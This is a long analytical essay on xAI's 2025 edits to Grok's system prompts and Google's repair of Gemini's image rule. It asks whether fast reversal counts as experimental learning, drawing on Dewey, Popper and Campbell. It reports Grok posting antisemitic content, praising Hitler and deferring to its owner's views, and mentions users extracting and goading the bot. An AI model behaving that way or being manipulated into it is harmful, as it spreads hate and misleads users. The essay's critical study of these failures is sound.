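Once the prompts were published, users would no longer have to get the chatbot to reveal them, as Walls and others had done in February. Stricter review was a response to both episodes, because xAI said that in each case one person had changed the instructions without the company's approval. The monitoring team was meant to shorten any future incident. xAI did not promise to test prompt changes before they reached users.

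xAI quickly kept its first promise and published Grok's system prompts. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that, of the major AI companies its writer checked, only xAI and Anthropic had made their system prompts public. The published text told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that an update from this period also told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The same ideas came up again in July.

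### July: a new line and some old instructions

In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this was correct. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. According to Neowin's *Musk disables Grok's text generation after 'anti-woke' chatbot praises Hitler*, he asked X users on about 21 June for "divisive facts" that xAI could use to train Grok. He wanted statements that were politically incorrect but true. Czopek found that many of the statements he received were false, including the claim that second-hand smoke doesn't exist.

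xAI's main account of what happened next is a long statement that the Grok account posted late on Friday 11 July. A Dutch-language page, *Groks instructies*, preserves the full text. Journalists at The Verge watched the prompts on GitHub. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* gives the minute at which new lines appeared there, and Peters, in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, recorded the removal of one of them two days later. The table keeps what xAI and Musk did or reported apart from what others saw. All times are Pacific, three hours behind the Eastern times that most reporters used.

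| Date (2025) | xAI and Musk | Users and reporters |
|---|---|---|
| June | Musk complains about Grok's sources and asks users for "divisive facts" | False claims among the replies (Czopek) |
| Fri 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" | |
| 5–6 July | | Grok repeats antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood; it also blames cuts backed by Musk and Trump for flood deaths in Texas |
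| Sun 6 July | 4:01 PM: xAI publishes new lines, one of them on "politically incorrect" claims | Some sources date the change to Monday |
| Mon 7 July | About 11 PM: a code update revives old instructions (*Groks instructies*) | |
| Tue 8 July | Morning: xAI notices bad replies. 3:13 PM: it switches the bot off. About 4 PM: the Grok account announces the removal of posts | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler spread; by 6:50 PM the "politically incorrect" line has gone from the published prompt (Peters) |
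| Wed 9 July | Musk calls Grok "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI launches Grok 4 in the evening | |
| 10–11 July | Late on 11 July, xAI apologises and blames the code update | Grok 4 searches for Musk's opinions; its prompt again allows "politically incorrect" claims |
| 12–13 July | xAI calls the searches undesirable and announces a fix to the model | Grok 4 Heavy gives its surname as "Hitler" |
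| Tue 15 July | xAI edits the prompts to stop the searches and the surname answers | Willison publishes the new wording |

On 6 July, xAI added an instruction that Grok's responses "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were "well substantiated". In other new lines, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to mention these instructions unless a user asked directly.

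Sources disagree about the date of the update. The Verge puts it at 7:01 PM Eastern on Sunday 6 July, a time taken from GitHub. NPR also says Sunday, as does The New York Times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. But Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that xAI had changed the prompt on Monday, and NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* places the change "in the past day". Sunday has the best support, but the time on GitHub only shows when xAI published the lines. Willison points out that the company copied its prompts there by hand, so the chatbot could have received them earlier or later.

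xAI didn't say who had written the lines. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought it unclear whether Musk was behind the changes. He had complained about Grok's use of the media and asked for "politically incorrect" facts, and two weeks later the instructions dealt with both points, in one case with the same phrase. This is good evidence that the lines carried out his wishes, whoever typed them.

### What happened on 8 July

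On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, attached antisemitic stereotypes to a surname and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It also produced violent sexual posts. NPR describes neo-Nazi accounts that goaded it into worse statements, but in some cases it brought up Nazi references without prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

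One widely shared thread began when Grok claimed to identify a woman in a video screenshot as someone celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. NPR found what appears to be the same video posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods. The X account that Grok tagged seemed to have nothing to do with her.

xAI says it noticed "undesired responses" that morning and switched the bot off on X at 3:13 PM, which means the bot kept posting for more than three hours after xAI noticed the problem. Peters saw it reply with only pictures, and NPR reports that the pictures later stopped too. According to a post on the Grok account at about 4 PM, xAI was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The post didn't include details of that action.

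By 6:50 PM, xAI had removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, where it had been public for just under 51 hours. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reports that xAI left other recent changes in place.

Turkey responded by blocking some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, according to Reuters reports cited by NPR. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, announced that Wednesday that she was stepping down, but she didn't link her departure to Grok.

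### xAI's explanation for July

The official explanation changed over the next few days. Tuesday's post thanked users for helping xAI find places "where training could be improved", which suggested that training was the problem. On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". The 11 July statement did not attribute the problem to the model or its training. It came from the Grok account, which normally posts text generated by the chatbot, but *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) judged it to be an official company statement.

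According to this statement, the fault lay in the code that prepares the bot's instructions before they reach the model. An update to this code went live at about 11 PM on 7 July and unintentionally appended a set of instructions that xAI had already retired. They remained active for 16 hours, which matches the time until the shutdown the next afternoon. If the account is right, nobody at xAI wrote new instructions or decided to bring back the old ones. The bug in Claude Code that deleted the model's reasoning similarly changed what the model received without changing the company's wording.

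xAI printed eleven revived instructions. Most of them were harmless, such as the rule to reply in the language of the post or the one against links. The company wrote that it had run "multiple ablations", tests in which one removes parts of the text to see which of them cause the trouble, and that these had singled out three passages:

- Grok was to be blunt and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct".
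- It was to work out a post's "tone, context and language" and match them in its reply.
- It was to answer "just like a human" and hold the reader's interest, without repeating what the post already contained.

The last two instructions could do damage on X. Suppose ten people in a thread are jeering at a football referee and one of them tags @grok. A model told to reflect the tone and write like a human will probably jeer too. In a thread of antisemitic posts, the same instructions make another antisemitic post more likely. xAI said the lines had led the bot to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever users had already brought into the thread, including hate speech.

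This is a plausible account of the worst hours, and it fits both Musk's remark about compliance and what reporters saw of users encouraging the bot. It explains the preceding days less well. Grok had posted the stereotypes about Hollywood before xAI published its new lines on Sunday evening, and more than a day before the code update. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* says xAI may have made other changes that it didn't publish. Musk had announced an improvement on Friday but didn't specify what it was, as Ha (2025) observed in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*.

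The explanation also omitted the line from 6 July, which many observers had blamed. Willison's "best guess" on 10 July was that this line and the one about media bias were the root of the problem. xAI removed the 6 July line on the day of the failure, but three days later it blamed different text, some of which Willison could not find in the history of the published prompts. The company never said whether it had tested the line and found it harmless, or why it had removed it.

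xAI listed several repairs. It had deleted the revived instructions and rebuilt the system around the bot. It had run further tests, which included simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, and it had added monitoring tools and steps before each release. It also promised to publish the bot's new prompt. The statement maintained that xAI had tested the bot before earlier releases too, with trials of its prompt against the kinds of people who use X. There are no published results from either set of tests.

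### Grok 4 and the edits of 15 July

xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July, about 29 hours after it had switched the bot off. It had planned the launch before the failure. Users soon found that the new model sometimes looked up its owner's opinions. Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer, and it searched X for posts by Musk on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and US immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango. The phrasing also mattered. When users asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, the model drew on a range of sources and even made tables of arguments for and against.

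Nothing in Grok 4's prompt told it to consult Musk. Willison thought the model most likely knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and inferred that his views were a guide to its own. xAI later gave a similar explanation, saying that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had written so that it could align itself with the company. On 13 July, The Decoder found a comment in the updated prompt in which xAI acknowledged that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and said it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

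Over the same weekend, Grok 4 Heavy, a version for subscribers who pay $300 a month, gave its surname as "Hitler". xAI explained that Grok has no surname, so the model searched the web for one and found the "MechaHitler" meme, which came from Grok's own output of 8 July. xAI had removed the old instructions, and many of the posts were gone, but headlines and jokes about them were still online.

xAI announced on Tuesday 15 July that it had "tweaked the prompts" to deal with both problems. Willison (2025) quotes the new text from the commits, GitHub's records of individual changes. To stop the model from adopting Musk's opinions, xAI added that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". If a user asked about such preferences, Grok was to give its own reasoned view.

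xAI addressed the surname in a separate commit to grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2. It instructed the model that for questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and that it should rely on what it already knew about itself and avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked" to this instruction, presumably because users could still get the model to search by asking it to.

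By then, the line on "politically incorrect" claims had changed several times. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a stricter version from instructions updated after the apology. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the 15 July edits seem to have removed the permission to make such claims from Grok 4's prompt.

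| When | Where | The line on "politically incorrect" claims |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Grok's published prompt | Added; claims must be "well substantiated" |
| 8 July | The same prompt | Removed |
| By 11 July | Grok 4's prompt | A similar permission is present |
| After the apology of 11 July | Updated instructions | Present; claims now need "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" |
| 15 July | Grok 4's prompt | Apparently removed (BusinessGhana) |

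*Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, also from 15 July, reports instead that xAI had removed the instruction and put it back shortly afterwards. The two reports may describe different files, since xAI keeps separate prompts for the chat assistant and the bot on X. BusinessGhana also includes among the new lines of 15 July the instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased, but xAI had already published it on 6 July, two days before switching the bot off.

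## The case that fast reversal is experimental learning

Between 6 and 15 July 2025, xAI added, removed, restored and reworded its line on "politically incorrect" claims. The edits look erratic, but they could also be successive trials of a rule. Google's pause and repair of Gemini's pictures of people could be a slower trial of another. Neither company has argued this in full. The case for it needs four premises:

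1. Nobody can foresee how a general instruction will act across millions of requests.
2. What happens when people use the chatbot is therefore evidence about the instruction.
3. A company that reverses a change quickly keeps its mistakes small.
4. A company that names the fault and amends the rule has learned from it.

### How much can a company foresee?

Arithmetic supports the first premise. Suppose an instruction spoils one answer in 10,000, and a company tries it on 1,000 randomly chosen requests before launch. The probability that the test turns up no bad answers is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. After launch, a million requests will produce about 100 bad answers, and a screenshot of one is enough to make the fault public.

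A company could try to write down a rule's exceptions beforehand, but this is hard even with very old rules. Elizabeth Anderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, discusses "Thou shalt not kill". Most people accept an exception for self-defence, but nobody can list every circumstance in which it applies, especially in a defensive war that also kills civilians. Google had a similar problem with requests for which Gemini shouldn't vary people's ethnicity, such as images of popes, medieval kings or a school photo from a Japanese village in the 1950s.

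Anderson's article is about John Dewey (1859–1952), an American pragmatist philosopher who judged ideas by the results of acting on them. In *Logic* (1938), Dewey observes that habits formed under uniform, mechanical conditions, as in much school and factory work, function only under those conditions. Google's instruction may have had a similar weakness. It was a sensible rule for the examples Google gave, which were football players and someone walking a dog.

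Companies can't foresee all the consequences of an instruction, but that doesn't excuse them for missing the likely ones. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey writes that people have a long record of past experiments in conduct, and that "lightly to disregard them is the height of foolishness". Illustrators have long matched their figures to the period, and OpenAI had been correcting its image generator's bias in public since 2022. The false pictures also weren't a one-in-10,000 failure among requests for medieval kings. Grok's February instruction told it to ignore sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, and the likely effect was plain from the wording.

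### Rules as hypotheses

Dewey gives the second premise its philosophical basis. He writes in *Human Nature and Conduct* that "principles exist as hypotheses with which to experiment". In *The Construction Of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he compares a moral law to a law in physics. Both are formulas for how to respond under certain conditions, and people test them by acting on them.

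Anderson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a value judgment can be tested because it has the form of a prediction that if we do something, certain things will happen and we will value them. She sums this up as "try it, you'll like it". For example, someone who can't digest lactose judges ice cream to be good, eats it and gets a stomach ache. She could give it up, take a pill or look for a lactose-free kind. Each option implies a different prediction, which she can test by trying that option.

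*Pragmatism and experimental bioethics* contrasts the pragmatist view with that of Beauchamp and Childress, who wrote a standard work on medical ethics and justify moral beliefs by fitting them into a coherent whole. Google's aim would probably have passed that test, because a wish to serve users of every background fits well with most of what a global company professes. The problem with the rule became clear only when the chatbot produced actual pictures.

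For Anderson, new complaints, regrets and disapprovals can all count against a hypothesis, but people shouldn't take them at face value, since some complaints are unreasonable and some disapproval comes from dogma. A user who asks for a historically accurate English king and gets an implausible one has a complaint that bears directly on the rule. But Musk's complaint in June 2025, that Grok was "parroting legacy media", followed an answer that was correct according to NPR. If xAI treated both kinds of complaint as equally good evidence, it could learn something false.

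A company also can't conclude that its new rule is right because the complaints have stopped. In *The Construction Of Good*, Dewey distinguishes between "satisfying" and "satisfactory". People who call something satisfying are reporting how they feel about it now, while people who call it satisfactory are predicting that it "will do", meaning that it will keep serving its purpose under conditions one can state. When xAI deletes a line from Grok's instructions and the angry posts stop, the result is satisfying, but whether it is satisfactory depends on how Grok handles the next few million requests.

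The second premise is therefore sound, provided the company judges which complaints are good evidence and keeps watching after they stop.

### Gemini's instruction in Dewey's stages

*Situation and inquiry* quotes Dewey's later work, where he defines inquiry as "the controlled or directed transformation of an indeterminate situation". A situation is indeterminate when people's usual ways of acting no longer work and they are unsure what to do. Inquiry is meant to change the situation so that they can act again.

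Dewey's *Logic* describes several stages of inquiry. People first have to turn their uncertainty into a problem they can state. In one of his examples, a fire breaks out in a crowded hall. The people inside don't know whether they will get out, but some facts are fixed, such as where the exits are and how crowds tend to behave. From these facts they think of a possible solution, reason about what would follow from it, and act on it to see whether it works.

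Google has not published the instruction behind Gemini's pictures of people, but Raghavan's February 2024 explanation gives enough detail to reconstruct it as a hypothesis.

| Dewey's stage | Gemini's pictures of people |
|---|---|
| Unsettled situation | Earlier image generators tend to draw a CEO as a white man, and critics object |
| Problem | Who should appear when the user hasn't said? |
| Proposed solution | Show a range of people, so that the feature works for users worldwide |
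| Reasoning about consequences | Football players will be of several ethnicities, and so will medieval kings unless the rule excludes them |
| Trial | Google launches the feature, and users get false historical pictures |
| Revised rule | Show a range for open requests; follow the request if it names a type of person or a cultural or historical context |

The old and revised rules give the same result for someone walking a dog but different results for a medieval king, so only the pictures of kings are evidence for the revised rule over the old one. The revision also keeps what was reasonable in the original. Dewey recommends this in *Human Nature and Conduct*, where he rejects the choice between throwing old rules away and sticking to them obstinately.

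The revised rule is still a hypothesis. Some requests are neither clearly open nor specific. "A royal banquet", for example, names no country or century, and a user might have Versailles in mind or no particular place. If Gemini's answers to such requests caused another outcry, Google would have evidence for a further revision. Dewey regards a generalisation as a tool that draws attention to what a new case has in common with old ones, and he expects people to improve it as they use it. On this view, the blog mathbabe's objection that no general rule of fairness works at scale is less damaging.

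The reconstruction fits badly in two places. The first is the fourth row of the table. Dewey expects people to work out what an idea implies before they act on it, but either nobody at Google saw that the rule would cover medieval kings or nobody acted on that knowledge. The second is Gemini's refusal to draw white people. Its cause is still unknown, so outsiders can't say which hypothesis failed or how Google revised it.

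### Popper's small steps

The third premise resembles an argument by the philosopher of science Karl Popper. According to the encyclopedia article *Piecemeal social engineering*, Popper thought that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict. Plans to remake a whole society rely on such predictions, so he accepted only small, gradual reforms that people keep amending as they learn from experience.

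The article describes this method as trial and error, but Popper meant something more demanding than changing a rule until the complaints stop. Econlib's *Fine tuning policy* quotes at length a passage in which his reformer proceeds by "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved", watches for unwanted consequences, and avoids reforms too complex for him to tell which cause had which effect.

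Speed does limit the damage from a bad instruction. The number of answers affected is roughly the number of requests per hour, multiplied by the share of users who receive the change and the hours it stays in place. A company can therefore halve the damage by halving either the hours or the share. By xAI's account, the revived instructions of July 2025 were active for 16 hours. If only 1% of the bot's users had received them, they would have affected about as many answers as a full release does in ten minutes. Popper's advice to keep reforms small applies to reach as well as duration, but xAI and Google (at the first launch) relied mainly on limiting duration. When Google brought back pictures of people in August 2024, it began with subscribers writing in English, which was closer to Popper's advice.

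A quick reversal can also show what caused the fault. Suppose, roughly as happened in February, that Grok names Musk as a spreader of misinformation before a line is added to its instructions, avoids his name while the line is there, and names him again after it is removed. The line is then the likely cause, and the sooner it is removed, the fewer other changes could explain the difference.

The method works best if a company changes one thing at a time. xAI had made several changes within four days before Grok's failure on 8 July, which made the cause harder to isolate. Google's pause was even less informative, because switching off all pictures of people stopped the bad ones without showing which part of the system had produced them.

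Econlib questions piecemeal reform in general, noting that the American health care system, which most people agree has serious flaws, is the product of many small reforms. Chatbot instructions can pile up in the same way. Each of the eleven lines that xAI revived was presumably written to fix some small problem, but together they helped to cause one of Grok's worst failures. Small changes improve a chatbot only if the company compares the results after each one, and a fast reversal doesn't guarantee that it will.

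Popper also wanted reformers to stop posing as prophets and "to look out for our mistakes", words quoted at the head of a chapter on piecemeal engineering in *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen 2014). Users and reporters exposed the faults in Gemini in 2024 and in Grok in February and May 2025. In July, xAI says, it noticed the bad replies itself. The third premise holds for the time between discovery and reversal, which was often short. It offers little evidence of how long a fault would last if nobody complained.

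### Did the companies name the fault?

Google used the language of learning. Raghavan wrote that Google was "grateful for users' feedback" and put his plans under the heading "Next steps and lessons learned". Pichai told staff that "we got it wrong" in a memo quoted by Michigan Public. Any company can write this after an embarrassment, but Raghavan's explanation is better evidence of learning because he identified the kind of request for which the rule failed and said what Gemini should have done instead.

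xAI's explanations vary in this respect. In February 2025, it removed the line but didn't say how Grok should handle unflattering claims about its owner, so there was no amended rule for a later trial. In May, it also promised to change its procedures, and a defender of xAI could say that a review process is a hypothesis too. xAI had expected its process to stop edits that nobody had approved, one got through, and the company amended the process.

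xAI's changing explanations in July can look evasive, but people who are still investigating do change their minds. Anderson gives the example of a doctor who reconsiders a diagnosis because the treatment has failed. xAI's ablation tests on the revived instructions are also a comparison of the kind Popper asks for. What counts against xAI is that it never said what had become of its earlier explanations, and that it left the "politically incorrect" line out of the final one.

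The newsletter The Batch, in *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, called xAI's decision to publish its prompts and OpenAI's decision to involve users earlier in testing "helpful steps". It also wanted AI companies to adopt strict procedures for introducing changes and testing the results. Dewey would probably have approved of publishing the prompts, because in *Human Nature and Conduct* he calls secrecy "a plea for non-inspection" and counts it among the ways people avoid looking impartially at what they do. However, the published files contain xAI's rules but not the results the company expects from them.

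Naming a fault and amending the rule are therefore a large part of learning, but the fourth premise omits the need to test the amended rule. The diagnosis may be wrong, and the company only finds out by trying the new rule and comparing the results again.

### Learning and moral progress

Gemini's critics disagreed about diversity as well as accuracy. Some objected to any deliberate variation of ethnicity in its images, while others thought it was a fair response to stereotypes. If either side judges Google's revised rule by its own view of diversity, it assumes that view is correct when it still needs to show why.

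Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes a way around this problem. She suggests that when a society changes its norms, we should look at how the change came about. If people arrived at the new norm through learning or discovery, we have some reason to believe that it is an improvement. She names two such processes, the reduction of bias and experiments in living, in which people try out a norm and find out what it is like to live with. Her examples come from the abolition of slavery.

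In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson says this kind of inquiry is about what people owe each other. Instructions for drawing football players are a much smaller matter than slavery, but they affect who appears in pictures and who is left out. Her approach also suits the Gemini dispute, because people who disagreed about diversity could agree that Gemini's pictures of German soldiers in 1943 were a mistake. A rule that Google amended because of those pictures is arguably better from both points of view.

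Bias reduction is a harder test for the companies to pass. Anderson (2015) argues that social power distorts moral beliefs, and that familiar arguments such as the Golden Rule did little to overcome the racism of slaveholding America. Dewey, whom she quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that people in authority easily come to believe that what they want is right and tend to lose touch with what others need. The few people who write a chatbot's instructions have this kind of authority over its answers. Complaints from users with different views can correct them, and in Google's case probably did.

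xAI's edit of 6 July does badly on this test. It followed complaints by the company's owner, and it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That made the chatbot less open to one source of correction and did nothing about the bias of the people who wrote its instructions.

### Does an experiment have to be intended?

Someone who trips on a loose stair and so discovers that it is loose hasn't done an experiment. The same objection applies to the chatbots. Google launched a product, and xAI's staff edited a text file. As far as anyone outside knows, neither company set out to test a hypothesis on its users. (Whether they would have been entitled to do so is a separate question.)

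Dewey's account of inquiry offers a good reply. According to *Dewey's Continuing Relevance to Thinking in Education*, inquiry begins with a problematic state of affairs, which may consist of unexpected consequences. The person on the stairs can guess that a nail has come out and push on the board to see whether it moves. That is an experiment, even though the fall was an accident. In the same way, xAI ran deliberate tests after 8 July in response to a failure it had not planned.

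The reply works, but it treats the repair as the experiment instead of the launch, so the repair has to meet Dewey's standard. In *The Construction Of Good*, Dewey insists that experimental method "does not signify random and aimless action" and needs ideas and knowledge to direct it. A company that deletes a line from its chatbot's instructions because people are angry, with no idea why the line failed, isn't experimenting in his sense.

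Some of the repairs follow, on a small scale, Dewey's view of how people should treat a rule. When Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions and for its own surname, xAI stated a cause for each behavior and wrote an instruction to address it. The company later tightened the instruction against searching.

An expectation that a company states only after a failure is harder to be sure about, because almost any failed rule can be described as a hypothesis in hindsight. This weakens the reconstruction of Google's first launch, since Raghavan did not describe the aim of showing a range of people until three weeks after that launch. But he published the revised rule six months before pictures of people returned, so the second launch began with a publicly stated expectation that any subscriber could compare with the pictures.

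## The case that it is unreviewed trial and error

xAI never said what it expected its line on "politically incorrect" claims to do, or whether the line had contributed to Grok's failure two days later. A critic of the learning account could argue that most edits to Grok were like this one. A company that changes an instruction, waits for complaints and changes it again may end up with a better chatbot, but it can't tell which change helped.

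The critic then has to explain what would have made these edits an experiment. Social scientists and philosophers have studied that question for decades, mostly as it applies to governments and new technologies.

### A governor's crackdown on speeding

In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that governments should try out programmes against social problems, find out whether they worked, and keep, change or drop them accordingly. He thought that most programmes ended without any evaluation that could be interpreted. In one of his examples, Governor Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut began an exceptionally severe crackdown on speeding after a record number of traffic deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives.

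Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross looked for other explanations. The weather might have been drier in 1956, or more drivers might have worn seat belts. Deaths went up and down every year, and three other falls in the 1950s were almost as large. Ribicoff had acted because 1955 was unusually bad, and a more ordinary year tends to follow such a year whatever the government does. Campbell thought this effect, called regression, was probably the most common source of self-deception in work on experimental reform.

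Deaths also fell in four similar states in 1956, so the crackdown probably didn't account for all of Connecticut's drop. But Connecticut improved faster than those states over the next few years, and Campbell concluded that the crackdown had some effect.

Companies also tend to edit a chatbot's instructions after an unusually bad answer. Suppose Grok gives an offensive answer to a certain question one time in 50. A user posts the answer, xAI edits a line, and a reporter asks the question again. The reporter has a 98% chance of getting an acceptable answer even if the edit did nothing. If the rate hadn't changed, the reporter would have to ask about 150 times before the chance of getting only acceptable answers fell below 5%. Counting complaints doesn't show whether the edit worked either, because complaints can fall when people lose interest in the story.

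### What to settle before a change

Campbell advised politicians to commit to solving a problem instead of to one solution. They could announce a policy "on an experimental basis" and promise to try a different one if there was no significant improvement after five years. He called administrators "trapped" if they had promised success so firmly that they couldn't risk an honest evaluation.

Stating an expectation beforehand can change what a result means. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, reported petty thefts rose sharply because his officers were now recording complaints they had previously left out. Wilson had predicted this rise, which would otherwise have looked like a failure.

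Musk's announcement on 4 July 2025 that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" was closer to the trapped administrator's position, since it left no room for a bad result. Raghavan was more careful, warning that Gemini might still produce embarrassing pictures after the repair. Neither statement was as specific as an expectation in Campbell's sense. xAI could have written, for example, that the new line should make Grok rely less on news reports without making it less accurate, and that the company would remove the line if accuracy fell.

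Campbell also recommended "staged innovation", in which a government introduces a reform gradually and chooses at random who gets it first. Those still waiting serve as a comparison group, so a staged release can show a change's effects as well as limit the damage. Suppose xAI had included the line of 6 July in the instructions for a random 1% of the bot's replies, and staff had then read 2,000 replies written with it and 2,000 without it, finding 20 bad replies in the first group and three in the second. If the line made no difference, each of the 23 bad replies would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance of at least 20 falling in the first would be 1 in 4,096. Users who goaded the bot would have affected both groups alike, so they couldn't explain the gap.

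A chatbot company can do this much more easily than a governor. It knows to the minute when an instruction changed, and it can ask the model the same question a thousand times each with and without that instruction.

It also needs to keep the results. Campbell wanted public records under bipartisan audit and political opponents free to add their own measures. In a later text, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, he also wanted citizens outside the bureaucracy to be able to dispute official analyses and propose other experiments. One reason was that an administrator who chooses the only measure can choose one that makes the programme look good, and a count of diverse pictures would have made Gemini look good.

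### People who never agreed to take part

Campbell offers the critic little on consent. He notes that officials who deal with clients one at a time can often assign treatments at random without the clients noticing, and he doesn't treat this as an objection. On the rights of the people affected, the critic can turn to the Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) defines a technology as experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology into society is therefore an experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one.

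He compared three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code of 1949, and adapted their requirements into 16 conditions for new technologies. Developers should first use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks. They should monitor the effects, be able and willing to stop, and scale up deliberately. The people affected should know what is going on, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and vulnerable people should have extra protection.

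Van de Poel does not require informed consent from every person a technology will affect. He argues that developers often can't identify all of those people, and that a single refusal would block the technology however much it benefited others. With a new technology, the information people need to make a considered choice also may not exist yet.

In July, Grok attached antisemitic stereotypes to a surname in public posts. People with that name may never have used the chatbot, and they had no chance to consent or withdraw, whereas Gemini's users could stop asking for pictures.

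Van de Poel does not count a new bridge of a known design as a new technology. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* instead treats being experimental as a matter of degree, so even a new bridge is slightly experimental. The chapter's view seems better suited to individual lines in a system prompt. A line telling Grok to answer in the language of the post is about as experimental as a bridge of a known design, while a line about politically incorrect claims, given to a bot that answers strangers in public, is much more experimental.

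Van de Poel's framework also supports the companies in some ways. He borrows David Collingridge's dilemma that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown but hard to change once they are clear. System prompts largely escape this problem, because a company can rewrite them as easily after a failure as before. Both companies were willing to stop, as van de Poel requires. He also accepts "trial-and-error learning", meaning learning from monitored use without formal hypotheses. A critic who demands a written expectation must therefore rely on Campbell.

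### The standards applied to Grok and Gemini

Together, these sources suggest six standards. The table applies them to the line xAI added on 6 July 2025 and to how Google paused and repaired Gemini's generation of pictures of people.

| Standard | Grok's line of 6 July 2025 | Gemini's pause and repair, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation written beforehand | None published | None published for the first launch; Google stated the revised rule six months before the relaunch |
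| Comparison | None published for this line; xAI reported tests only of the revived instructions | Google claimed "substantial improvement" but gave no figures |
| Limited exposure | No sign of a partial release | Most countries at the first launch; English-language subscribers first at the relaunch |
| Record | Published wording, without reasons or results | Neither instructions nor results published |
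| Independent review | xAI had promised stricter review in May, but didn't say who approved the line | Several internal reviews before the first launch, according to Bloomberg's sources; no outside review known |
| Consent or protection | No warning to users or to people the bot might describe | No warning at first; the pause then protected everyone |

Both companies may have internal records that would fill some of these gaps. On the public evidence, the critic's charge fits the Grok line well. It fits Google's first launch only in part, because people other than the authors seem to have reviewed the feature. It fits the relaunch poorly, because by then Google had stated a rule and started with a smaller group. "Unreviewed" applies best to Grok's February and May edits, which xAI said had bypassed its approval.

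xAI blamed a single unnamed employee in February and someone it didn't identify in May. Campbell advised against using evaluations to judge individual administrators, because people who feel threatened by measurement will sabotage it. He wanted evaluators to compare policies. Finding out who wrote a line doesn't show what the line did to Grok's answers, and xAI published no such findings for either edit.

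### Correcting an instruction and questioning its aim

A company could meet all six standards and still pursue a bad aim very efficiently. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished between correcting errors and questioning the aim itself. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, gives the example of a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold, which corrects the error but leaves the setting unexamined. Argyris calls this single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68 degrees is the right temperature.

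xAI's changes to the July line look like single-loop learning. The successive versions set different terms for politically incorrect claims, but xAI didn't explain publicly why a chatbot needed encouragement to make them at all. Google also kept its aim of showing a range of people and changed the cases in which it applied.

Single-loop learning is often enough. If Google's aim was sound, it only needed a better rule. It becomes a problem when an organisation improves its controls to avoid a harder discussion. Argyris describes the top managers of a large newspaper, who competed with one another and insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve their problems. A year later, some errors had disappeared, but the managers were as competitive as before and the new system hid the more difficult errors.

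The measures xAI promised in May have a similar limit. A review process can stop unapproved edits, but not a bad line whose aim the reviewers share. xAI has never called the line of 6 July unauthorised.

However, Argyris's theory has a weakness as evidence against xAI. The article *Chris Argyris* notes that he and his associates did most of the research behind it, and that he found almost everyone he studied acted on assumptions that inhibit double-loop learning. If nearly every organisation has this fault, the theory can't show that xAI did worse than others.

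### Are these laboratory standards?

A defender might object that the critic is treating ordinary product work like medical research. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) notes that Steve Jobs could launch the iPhone without long public scrutiny, even though its effects on society were uncertain, whereas a new cancer drug would have needed about a decade of trials. Most people accept this difference, partly because a bad drug can kill the person who takes it. A bad line in a system prompt usually does much less harm.

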